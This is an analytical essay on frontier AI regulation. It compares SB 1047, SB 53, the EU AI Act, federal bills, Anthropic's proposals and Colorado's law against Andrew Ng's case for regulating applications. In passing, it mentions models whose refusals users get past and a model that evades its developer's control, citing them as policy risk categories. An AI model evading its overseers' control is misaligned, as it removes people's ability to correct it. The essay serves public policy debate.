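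The third problem is that capabilities spread quickly. In 2023 the most advanced models cost tens of millions of dollars to train but far less to run, which meant many more people could misuse such a model than could make one. Capabilities can spread when a developer publishes a model's weights, when someone steals them, or when a competitor trains a similar model. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA model only to researchers who applied for them, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. About seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-3, DeepMind had a model that outperformed it.

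A model can be stolen before it is released, so a law that applies only to finished products comes too late to prevent the theft. Anderljung and colleagues still regard open models in general as a public good, but they would delay the release of dangerous ones, much as security researchers keep a newly discovered flaw secret until the software's maker has fixed it.

Each problem makes the others worse. A developer could release a model with a dangerous ability that its tests missed, users could get past the model's refusals, and someone could copy the weights. A regulator who then discovered the danger could punish the developer but could not take the model away from anyone who had a copy.

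The paper proposes safety standards, reports to regulators and some means of enforcement. It also discusses government licenses, but only for the riskiest work, and says they could be excessive for the models of 2023. It warns that hasty rules might write outdated ideas into law or burden safety research. SB 1047 included testing and reporting requirements but no licenses.

### Few developers, many users

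A regulator of frontier models would have few companies to watch. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, estimates that international oversight could concentrate on five to ten companies, and that a company capable of frontier training runs does only one or two a year. That makes 5 to 20 runs a year to examine. By comparison, a chatbot with 100 million users who each send ten messages a week would receive a billion messages a week.

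Regulators of uses make rules, investigate complaints and punish offenders, so they don't need to read all of those messages. This approach works well enough when society can tolerate some failures, but poorly when one message in a billion could contribute to thousands of deaths.

Developers also have tools that nobody downstream has. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025) point out in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, a study of British AI policy, that developers usually know more than their customers about how a model works. Developers can also change the model's training data or teach it to refuse certain requests, and if they do this well, every product built on the model benefits. The study adds, more speculatively, that a fault in one popular model could damage many products at once, and it compares the leading developers to the largest banks, which governments also regulate directly.

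Testing a model once may not be enough, because fine-tuning and new tools can change what it does. The argument also depends on frontier training staying expensive. Belfield says his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms made huge data centers unnecessary. Even now, some of the few frontier developers may be beyond a regulator's reach. Ritchie and colleagues list DeepSeek, a Chinese company, among the leading developers, and American or British regulators could not easily inspect it.

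The other part of the argument is that punishment after the event is much less useful against terrorists. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), an essay on the site fast.ai, defends rules on applications partly because they can make the people most responsible for a harm directly liable. That works well for a biased lending program, because the lender can be found and can pay. But if a terrorist attack killed 1,000 people, the loss would be about $10 billion at the value per life that US agencies use. No ordinary attacker could pay that, and some live abroad or don't expect to survive.

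Simon Last, a co-founder of the software company Notion, used a similar argument against critics who wanted the law to cover only harmful uses. In one of two opposing essays on SB 1047 in the Los Angeles Times (Last and Lekas, 2024), he pointed out that cyberattacks and the use of bioweapons are already illegal. He thought the bill would add a missing way to prevent the harm. Its duties did apply before any harm occurred, but its main penalty applied only after harm or an imminent threat, so prevention would have depended on companies complying before the state could fine them.

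### Replies from Marcus, Bengio and Hinton

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime skeptic of large language models, replied to Ng the day after Ng's criticism of the bill appeared. In *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*, Marcus accused Ng of leaving society to "pick up the tab" even for a disaster that cost half a billion dollars. He compared this to the way factories once dumped toxic chemicals at no cost to themselves.

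Suppose testing and safeguards cost a developer $5 million and reduce the chance of a $500 million disaster from 3 percent to 1 percent. They cut the expected loss by $10 million, so they are worth buying. But a developer that would pay nothing after the disaster has little financial incentive to buy them, apart from protecting its reputation. This is a serious objection to Ng's argument, because developers' inability to guarantee safety doesn't show that other people should bear the whole loss.

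Marcus also asked which of the annual reports, the off switch and the safety tests would stifle developers. Explosives have good and bad uses too, he wrote, and the law still regulates how companies make them and who may buy them. He was less fair when he claimed that Ng wanted "an absolute free pass for AI", since Ng had already proposed strict rules for risky applications. Marcus was defending the early draft, which included the perjury clause, and wanted the bill to be stronger.

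Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, who wrote the essay opposite Last's, objected that developers would have to foresee and prevent every possible misuse. In an open letter to Fei-Fei Li, Marcus disputed this reading, saying the bill required reasonable safeguards against a few severe harms, not a prediction of every use. The bill's final text supports Marcus. Lekas's stronger objection was that there were no generally accepted standards for measuring the risks of frontier models. Anderljung and colleagues had also noted the lack of good tests, but they took it as a reason for governments to invest in developing them.

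Yoshua Bengio's main defense of the bill, *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation* (Fortune, 2024), was also a reply to Li, and it addresses the application argument only indirectly. It gives the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to generate child sexual abuse material. The developer's terms of use prohibited this, but the model was already public, and "we can never go back". Here a rule on use failed to control a released model. SB 1047 would not have helped, because this kind of harm was not on the bill's list of harms, but Bengio worried that the same thing could happen with far more capable models.

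He also wrote that companies should not "grade their own homework", while praising the bill for relying on developers' own risk assessments. The two remarks are consistent only if someone else checks those assessments, as the outside auditors in the final text would have done.

Bengio has debated LeCun many times. *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously*, an essay on Bengio's own site, answers several arguments like LeCun's without saying who makes them. One is that human-level AI is decades away and that nobody can regulate what doesn't exist yet. Bengio replies that nobody can be sure of the date, and that laws and treaties can take years or decades to put in place. This is a good answer to LeCun's later argument about the limits of current models, but it doesn't address his older view that the law should regulate applications.

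In his essay, Bengio also doubts that existing laws and companies' self-interest are enough, because a company can profit from a risk that falls on others. His examples are fossil fuels and thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects. Thalidomide is a strong argument for testing medicines before sale, but Ng already accepts such tests for medical products. To use the example against Ng, one must also show that a general-purpose model should count as a product.

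In *Senator Wiener's Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, Geoffrey Hinton recalled that forty years earlier nobody, including him, would have predicted how far AI would progress. He called for "legislation with real teeth". These remarks explain why he wanted a law, but not why it should apply to models rather than uses.

Hinton also signed a joint statement with employees of leading AI companies that bears more directly on Ng's argument. According to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024), the signatories considered it "feasible and appropriate" for developers to test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm, and to put reasonable safeguards in place. Some of them worked at the companies that would have run the tests. They did not claim that developers could guarantee safety, and the bill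 did not require such a guarantee.

Bengio and Hinton also wrote a joint appeal with the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024) argued that if the risks really are science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies could still mind, because audits and delays cost money even if no disaster comes. The four also complained that sandwich shops and hairdressers face more regulation than AI systems that could cause a catastrophe. Two years later Ng used the example of hair braiders to argue for less regulation. Neither comparison is much help to a reader who doesn't already have a view of how large the risk from AI is.

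### Three cases under both kinds of law

The table compares how a law on uses and a frontier AI bill modeled on SB 1047 apply to three cases. In the first, a hospital's diagnostic tool misses tumors. In the second, a website turns photographs of real people into sexual images. In the third, a person asks a general assistant to find a flaw in a hospital network's software and write code to exploit it, then breaks in. Existing laws on uses differ from place to place, so the entries for the law on uses show what such a law can require.

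| Case | Law on uses: before harm | Law on uses: after harm | Frontier AI bill: before harm | Frontier AI bill: after harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic tool misses tumors | The tool's maker must show that it is safe enough to sell | The maker, and perhaps the hospital, must compensate patients if at fault | No duty concerning this error | No duty |
| Website makes sexual deepfakes | The operator must not offer the service; users must not make the images | Victims can sue and prosecutors can bring charges | No duty concerning this harm | No duty |
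| Person uses a general assistant to attack a hospital network | The attacker must not break in; the hospital and its software suppliers must keep their systems secure | Prosecutors can charge the attacker; regulators can penalize a hospital or supplier that neglected security | The developer must test whether the model could enable a major attack on infrastructure and take reasonable care with safeguards | The Attorney General can sue a developer that failed in its duties, if the harm is large enough |

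In the first two cases, only the law on uses helps the victims. It can place duties on a company that knows exactly what its product is for and that a victim can find. States have already passed such laws. Lekas cited Indiana, Minnesota, Texas, Washington and California as states with laws on intimate deepfakes or on AI in election advertising. If a legislature passed only a bill like SB 1047, neither group of victims would gain any new protection.

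In the third case, the bill places a duty on a company that the criminal law on hacking doesn't cover. But an attack that closed one hospital for a week and cost $20 million would fall far below the bill's $500 million threshold, so it would qualify only if it caused mass casualties. The developer would still have had to test the model and add safeguards before release, because the same capabilities could be used in a larger attack. Those safeguards might also stop the smaller one.

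Supporters of application rules can answer that the attack is already a crime, and that lawmakers can put duties on the hospital, the companies that write its software and the suppliers that connect to its network. They can require hospitals to keep backups and software makers to repair flaws quickly. These measures protect patients against an attacker who uses a foreign model, an old model or no AI at all, which a duty on one American developer can't do. Anderljung and colleagues support similar measures against biological weapons. They want DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for dangerous sequences, in addition to any limits on models.

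Under Ng's approach, the law could also require the provider of a chatbot such as ChatGPT to monitor its users for attackers, but a developer that only publishes model weights has no users to monitor.

The answer is weakest on time, because a new model can give many attackers better tools on the same day, while hospitals and suppliers improve their security slowly. If 5,000 hospitals run the same faulty software and 95 percent of them install the fix within a month, 250 are still exposed, and an attacker needs only one. Ng himself accepts that defenders need time to catch up. A duty to test a model before release could give software makers time to fix flaws first, provided that no similar model is already available. Some other kinds of attack have no equivalent of a software fix, so the developer's duty may have to do more than give defenders time.

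### Rules on models as well as uses

Most advocates of duties on developers would keep the rules on applications and add to them. Anderljung and colleagues call frontier regulation one part of a broader set of policies and say that the harms of existing systems also need urgent attention. Most of Ng's opponents therefore question whether rules on applications are enough, although his slogan about regulating applications instead of technology can give the impression that lawmakers have to choose between the two.

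Ritchie and colleagues answer Ng's Senate statement by arguing that many industries have rules at several stages. A drug company must show that a medicine is safe enough before selling it, doctors must prescribe it appropriately, and patients may not resell it. Aircraft makers, airlines and pilots also have their own duties. These examples show that regulating a product's users doesn't rule out regulating its maker. They are weaker evidence that a maker can be held to a test for a product with no particular purpose, since a drug company seeks approval for a stated use.

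The authors are not neutral in this debate. Anderljung helped write both papers, and all three authors were at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group. But they take some objections more seriously than they take Ng's, including that strict rules could drive companies out of Britain, whose market is small, and that rules on frontier AI could slow economic growth.

In reply to the second objection, they argue that most of the economic gains will come from people using AI, not from companies developing it. Rules on a few developers might therefore cost the economy less than rules on every user. This argument is plausible for modest requirements such as testing and reporting, but less convincing if the rules lead a developer to withhold a model, which is the outcome Ng worries about most.

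Their own proposal is meant to keep that cost down. Developers of the most advanced systems would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society, protect their models from theft and give relevant information to regulators, customers and users. The law would state these aims and leave companies some freedom in how they meet them. A regulator would have the expertise and power to act against companies that didn't. The British government had promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but had not introduced them when the paper appeared.

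## Laws and proposals that regulate models, companies or both

While Britain waited for its bill, the European Union already had binding rules for developers of general-purpose models in its AI Act of 2024. The European Commission had first designed the act to regulate uses of AI.

### How the EU AI Act came to cover models

The Commission's draft of April 2021 sorted AI systems by their intended purpose. It would have banned a few practices, such as social scoring by public authorities. Companies that sold systems for listed high-risk uses, including hiring, credit scoring, exam grading and border control, would have had to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. The draft would have imposed few or no new duties on most other software. A general-purpose model didn't fit this scheme because it has no particular purpose. LeCun was skeptical of the draft at the time, although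 it fairly closely followed his principle of regulating applications.

ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while the European Parliament and the national governments were still revising the draft. Leaving models out of the draft also posed a practical problem. A small firm that built a hiring tool on a large company's model would have to answer for the tool's accuracy, but it could not see the model's training data or change how the model was trained. In December 2022 the governments proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, and in June 2023 Parliament proposed separate duties for providers of the underlying models.

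France, Germany and Italy objected in a joint paper in November 2023, when the negotiations were almost over. They argued that the Act should regulate applications of AI rather than the technology itself, because the risks lay in the applications. Under their proposal, developers would have published a short description of each model's abilities and limits and followed codes of conduct, with no penalties at first. Ng made much the same argument to US senators a few weeks later. France and Germany also had companies to protect, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which were training models to compete with American ones.

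The compromise of December 2023 kept the rules on uses and added duties for models. Every developer of a general-purpose model must write technical documentation, inform the firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. Developers of open models are exempt from the first two duties unless the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer of any model that poses such a risk, open or closed, must also test it (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the risks found, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

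The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of SB 1047's threshold. Training a model with 200 billion weights on 10 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is over the Act's threshold but far below SB 1047's. A developer can contest the presumption by arguing that its model lacks the most advanced capabilities, and the Commission can designate a smaller model on other grounds, such as how many businesses use it. This makes the threshold less arbitrary than SB 1047's but gives officials more discretion.

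These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and developers of models already on the market at that time have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce the duties only since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself and order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a developer up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, the maximum is €600 million, many times what SB 1047 would have imposed for a first violation.

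Developers can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. This partly preserves the three governments' idea, but a company that declines to sign, as Meta did in 2025, can still be penalized for violating the Act.

The Act's duties mostly depend on a model reaching the European market, so it regulates internal use much less. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a training run will pass the threshold, and must consider the model's risks before release if it intends to sell it. Most of these rules probably wouldn't apply to a company that trained a model only for its own research.

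### The company as the thing to regulate

Internal use is one reason some people would rather regulate the company than the model or the application. Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump administration, and Ketan Ramakrishnan, a law professor, made this case in a Carnegie Endowment paper, *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). Their rules would target the few large firms that develop the most powerful AI, identified by a measure such as how much they spend on AI research and development.

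They think training computation is becoming a worse guide to what a model can do, because developers now get large improvements from further training on particular skills and from letting models reason longer before answering. Many risks also come from the company's conduct rather than from any one model. Whether thieves can steal the weights depends on the company's security, and whether anyone notices a dangerous internal experiment depends on its management and on whether employees can safely speak up. Bank supervisors similarly examine a bank's reserves and controls instead of approving each loan.

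Basing a law's threshold on company spending instead of model size can reverse who is covered. Suppose a company spends $5 billion a year on AI research and trains three models with 4 × 10^25 operations each. None of them would have been a covered model under SB 1047, but a law that applied to companies spending over $1 billion would cover all three. A start-up that raised $150 million for a single run above 10^26 operations would have been covered by SB 1047 but not by the law on companies. Ng would welcome that exemption because he worries about the cost of rules to small developers.

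One objection to a spending trigger is that a small company can train a dangerous model, and that this gets easier as methods improve. DeepSeek reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost less than $6 million, not counting earlier research. A company could also move its riskiest work to a subsidiary, although a law can count the spending of affiliated firms together. A spending trigger also catches some companies that spend heavily on AI without building anything close to the most capable models. Combining a test of the company with a test of its models would exclude those companies, but it would still miss small companies that train dangerous models.

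Laws that regulate companies can be strict or lenient. Ball's own draft law, in Hyperdimensional's *Be It Enacted*, uses research spending only to trigger disclosure requirements. The largest developers would have to publish how they test for severe risks, and developers of widely used language models would have to publish how they intend the models to behave. Courts would deal with actual harm under existing law, and states could not pass several kinds of AI law for three years. Ball writes that his proposal "does not regulate the development of the technology itself", so his position is closer to Ng's than his choice to regulate companies suggests.

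The experts Governor Newsom convened after vetoing SB 1047 were more willing to keep several triggers in use. In *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) call thresholds "often imperfect but necessary tools". They advise lawmakers to decide what a rule is for before choosing a measure, such as training computation or the number of users. For example, the number of users is a sensible trigger for requiring reports on everyday harms, but a poor one for requiring tests of whether a model can help someone make a weapon. Lawmakers should also be able to replace the measure itself when it stops working. SB 1047 would have let an agency update the number of operations but not switch to another measure.

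Bommasani and colleagues recommended more public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, outside evaluation and a system for reporting harmful incidents, but they did not endorse any particular bill. In his veto message, Newsom had faulted SB 1047 for ignoring where people use AI, yet his own experts concentrated on frontier models because they understood that to be his request.

### What the states kept from SB 1047

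Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Senator Wiener. The law uses both a model threshold and a company threshold. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning, and most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million.

A large developer must publish and follow a plan that explains how it assesses catastrophic risks, reduces them and protects its models' weights. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. When the developer releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from its internal use of models, normally every three months. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives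 are in imminent danger. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reports that Anthropic backed the bill because it thought the federal government was acting too slowly.

SB 53 has no general duty of reasonable care, no ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, no required shutdown capability and no annual audit. It does not make developers liable when others misuse their models, so it avoids much of what Ng objected to in SB 1047. But the state has little power over a developer that publishes a weak plan and follows it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties.

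There is some evidence that companies treat the plan as a formality. Anthropic wrote a separate compliance document for SB 53 alongside its main safety policy. The blogger thezvi concludes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that developers will write one submission for the law and another "for real" if they have to. That may be too harsh, since a company might have good legal reasons to promise less in a binding document than in a voluntary one, but the law still binds the company only to the lesser promise.

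New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that legislators replace most of the text with rules close to California's. The amended law has no such ban and takes effect on January 1, 2027. It keeps SB 1047's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, creates an office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, and allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for a later one.

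Illinois also has a frontier law, SB 315. In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues noted that Illinois and New York legislators were considering bills that combined published safety plans with annual third-party audits. SB 1047 would have required such audits but SB 53 doesn't, so requiring them is an obvious way for another state to be stricter than California without reviving SB 1047's duty of reasonable care.

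### The FRONTIER Act

The most developed federal bill began as a 269-page discussion draft released in June 2026 by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to hire licensed auditors every six months and give them full access to records, staff and systems. Penalties could reach $1 million per violation per day.

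The draft would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) explains that states would have kept their general laws and their authority over what happens at or after a model's deployment. Like the White House proposal that Ng backed, the draft used his distinction to divide power between the federal and state governments, but under the draft Congress itself would have regulated development.

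The safety provisions became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The Los Angeles Times commentary *This California Republican has a plan for controlling AI* (2026) called it the strongest federal AI regulation yet proposed. The bill would apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 operations, and its requirements would increase with the developer's size (sponsors' summary in Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). Developers would have to publish information about their models, write plans for severe risks, report incidents and submit to review by independent verification organizations.

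The government would license these organizations and could revoke the licenses of those that did poor work. The bill would hold both developers and verifiers to one standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let verifiers choose the tests. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of regulation and supports the bill, argues that fixed rules could not keep up with the technology. But verifiers might compete for business by being lenient, and the government might find out only after a failure. Even Fathom wanted officials to be able to act before a catastrophe is imminent.

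On November 19 Trahan published an outline of a stricter version of the July bill. The July bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The outline would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal one, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). It would also require disclosures and audits when a company uses AI to help build new models with little human involvement. Application rules are unlikely to cover this internal use. Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

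Trahan had still not released the bill's full text by November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a vote in December. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, someone will have to reintroduce it.

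At a debate in Washington on December 1, Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, argued against a three-year freeze on state laws, saying "three years is a lifetime in AI". Matt Schruers, who leads a technology trade group, replied that companies need a single standard and that conflicting state rules are hardest on small businesses (Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Schruers has a point about cost, but a law limited to a few very large developers puts little of that cost on small firms.

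### Anthropic's draft and Amodei's principles

In October 2026 Anthropic confirmed that it was showing lawmakers its own draft bill. The draft would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's control.

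Independent evaluators would examine developers and their models periodically and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. Developers could pay the evaluators directly, as long as the fee didn't depend on the result. To stop a model, the department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and other agencies could not intervene. The bill would also replace state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

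Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the threshold is very high and that the list leaves out harms such as fraud. SB 53 uses the same figures of 50 people and $1 billion, but to define the risks a developer must study, whereas Anthropic's draft uses them to limit when the government may act. The omission of fraud is easy to defend, since a law on uses can deal with it. The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If tests showed that a model could guide a novice through making a pathogen, but nobody was known to be trying, a judge might well decide that the danger wasn't imminent, although supporters of frontier AI bills would want the government to act at that point.

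Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's draft bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act (CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*).

Six weeks later, Anthropic's chief executive asked for much more in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He argues that developers and governments can make the danger from AI much larger or smaller. In his view, whether someone can misuse a system for a cyberattack depends on the developer's safeguards and tests. Ng says the same kind of harm depends mostly on the application. Both can be right, because an attack needs an attacker as well as a model that will help.

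Amodei's proposals would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess risks when they start training a new frontier model, when they start using it internally, and when they release it. Government agencies or licensed third parties would test the models, and regulators could stop training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with nearly the same access as employees. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* compares this arrangement to bank supervision.

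Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more capable model to develop the next one. Safety work could continue during this period, which an agency could extend. The wait is meant to keep people in control as AI systems do more of the work of improving AI. Regulators could also block models that passed certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. He prefers such levels to caps on computing power but proposes no figures.

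Common Dreams (2026) quotes Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI, who thinks the waiting periods are "too fast". A calculation supports him. If training took no time, a 60-day wait would permit about six new model generations a year, and a 90-day wait about four. The real number would be lower, but because of training time rather than the wait. The wait's main use is probably to give researchers time to study each model before it influences the next.

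Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project raise a more basic objection to testing before release. They argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose, so official approval could make reckless development look safe. Their argument counts against relying on tests alone, but they do not conclude that governments should leave models unregulated. The bill that goes furthest, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development until federal rules exist.

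Amodei moved away from his company's draft, or at least beyond it, on two points. He wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable when they fail to take reasonable care, even if they have complied with AI regulations. This liability proposal is closer to SB 1047 than anything in SB 53 is. Bullock praised the essay but pointed out that the only federal bill Anthropic had promoted did little of what the essay describes. He predicted that the company would keep opposing strong laws.

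According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), Anthropic voluntarily postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027. It is also trying out a 14-day waiting period, at most a quarter as long as the one Amodei would require by law.

### The White House against state rules on development

The Trump administration has opposed most of these measures. Its legislative framework of March 2026, which Ng supported, rejects a new federal body to regulate AI broadly. It instead recommends industry-led standards and oversight by existing agencies in particular sectors, according to *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026). The framework states that "States should not be permitted to regulate AI development". It also states that they should not penalize developers when other people break the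 law with their models, which would turn Ng's objection to liability into a limit on state law.

Congress has not enacted the framework. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. President Trump then signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court and denying some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so SB 53 remains in force.

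Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects them to try to pass an AI bill in the new year. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each house. With at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, Democrats would need about 31 more votes in the House and 11 in the Senate.

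### Colorado's attempt to regulate uses

Colorado tried something like the approach Ng recommends. Its AI Act of 2024 covered systems that made or strongly influenced important decisions about people, in areas such as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care, regardless of the model's size. Developers and deployers had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Deployers also had to assess each system's impact every year, tell people when AI was involved in a decision, and let them correct errors and appeal a bad result. Firms with fewer than 50 employees could be exempt from some of these duties.

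The law was due to take effect in February 2026, but legislators postponed it to the end of June after businesses complained about the cost. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled, so the original duties never took effect. The new law relies mainly on notifying the people affected. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, says the replacement drops "many important safety and testing requirements".

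Colorado's law on uses would have been no lighter than rules on models, at least in the number of companies covered. SB 53 imposes its full set of duties on a handful of developers, whereas the Colorado law would have applied to employers, lenders, landlords and insurers across the state. Even a modest duty can become expensive in total when it applies to everyone who uses a technology. To take invented figures, if 2,000 of these businesses had each spent $50,000 a year on compliance, the total would have been $100 million, twice what ten frontier developers would pay at $5 million each.

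Ng could reply that Colorado's law was a poor way to regulate uses of AI. He wants lawmakers to specify outcomes and demand more of products with more users, whereas much of the Colorado law concerned assessments and procedures. That defense is fair, though SB 1047's supporters could likewise say that a better bill would have answered his complaints. Colorado's rules also addressed discrimination, which SB 53 does not, so repealing them and keeping SB 53 leaves applicants for jobs and loans with less protection.

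### Export law used on two models

In June 2026 the US government restricted two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, without any statute on frontier AI. It used export law to require a license for foreigners to use them. That law can apply inside the United States, even to a company's own staff, because giving a foreign national controlled technology can count as exporting it to that person's country. Anthropic suspended its most advanced models for nearly three weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

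The restriction applied to the models, whatever people were using them for, which counts against the view that the United States has chosen to regulate only applications. A government that believes a model is dangerous will probably look for some power to control it, and if no law was written for that purpose, it will use one written for something else.

Export law is a crude substitute. It controls who receives a technology, so under the license rule a Canadian safety researcher would have lost access while an American criminal kept it. It doesn't require a developer to test a model or improve its safeguards. It also generally exempts technology that is already public, so it is nearly useless once a developer has published a model's weights. This experience may have influenced the provision in Anthropic's October draft that requires the Commerce Department to persuade a judge before stopping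 a model.

### The laws and proposals compared

The table lists the main rules on models and companies, with Colorado's original law for comparison. "Before release" means some duty or restriction can apply before the public has access.

| Law or proposal | What it regulates | Trigger | Before release? | Internal use? | Open weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, model duties (in force) | General-purpose models on the EU market | Generality; further duties presumed above 10^25 operations | Yes | Mostly not, if the model never reaches the market | Yes, with exemptions unless there is systemic risk |
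| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers and their frontier models | 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Yes, through the published plan | Yes, through plans and summaries sent to the state | Yes |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Developers and their frontier models | Close to SB 53 | Yes, through the published plan | Yes, through the plan | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Developers of frontier models | 10^26 operations; duties increase with company size | Yes, through risk plans | The November outline adds audits of AI used to build AI | Yes, since the trigger is training |
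| Anthropic's draft (proposed) | Frontier developers and their most powerful models | For a suspension, imminent risk to more than 50 people or of over $1 billion in damage | Yes, with a judge's order | Yes, with a judge's order | Release can be blocked, but not copies already public |
| Amodei's principles (proposed) | Frontier companies | Levels of capability set by an agency | Yes, from the start of training | Yes | Release can be blocked, but not copies already public |
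| Colorado AI Act of 2024 (replaced) | Systems used for important decisions about people | The kind of decision | Some duties on developers and deployers | Only for such decisions, for example about employees | Only when part of such a system |
| Export restriction of June 2026 (lifted) | Access to two named models | The user's nationality | Possible, though these models were already in use | Yes, for foreign employees | Generally not, once public |

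## Whether the comparison with electric motors holds

Most of these laws and bills put duties on a general-purpose model before anyone has decided what to use it for. Ng thinks this would be absurd for motors. In his Senate statement, *AI is a General Purpose Technology with numerous beneficial uses*, he says, "It makes sense to regulate medical devices, biological products, and weapons. Not motors." The comparison supports his conclusion only if the law is right to leave general-purpose components alone, and if the reasons for doing so also apply to models.

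### Components that the law already regulates

US law does regulate motors. The federal rule *Energy conservation standards and effective dates* (eCFR) sets a minimum efficiency for industrial motors of each size, which its older provisions call "general purpose" motors. The minimum applies whether a company makes the motor separately or as part of another machine. A common type of 100-horsepower motor must turn at least 95.4 percent of its electricity into mechanical power, rising to 96.2 percent for motors made from June 2027. At full load, the higher standard cuts the waste from about 3.6 to 2.9 kilowatts.

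The Department of Energy's *Energy Conservation Program* (2014) traces these efficiency standards for motors to a 1975 law on saving energy. A motor wastes about as much electricity in a pump as in a conveyor belt, so officials don't need to know which machine it will go in. Such a rule makes Ng's slogan literally false, but he can easily accept it, and it barely weakens his argument, because wasted electricity has nothing to do with misuse.

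Aircraft engines are a more serious counterexample, because the rules for them concern safety. Under the U.S. Code's section on type certificates (2019), the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies an engine's design separately from that of any aircraft and can require any tests it considers necessary. The engine's maker must also analyze every failure it can reasonably expect, although it may not know which aircraft will use the engine. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Safety analysis* therefore lets the maker assume a typical installation, as long as it states its assumptions.

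A model developer could similarly assume that customers will give the model internet access and tools for running code, record that assumption, and test the model under those conditions. The method would work less well than it does for engines, because aircraft engines all power flight, while customers use models for thousands of unrelated tasks. Still, it is a reasonable answer to Ng's claim that regulators can't judge a component without a concrete use in mind.

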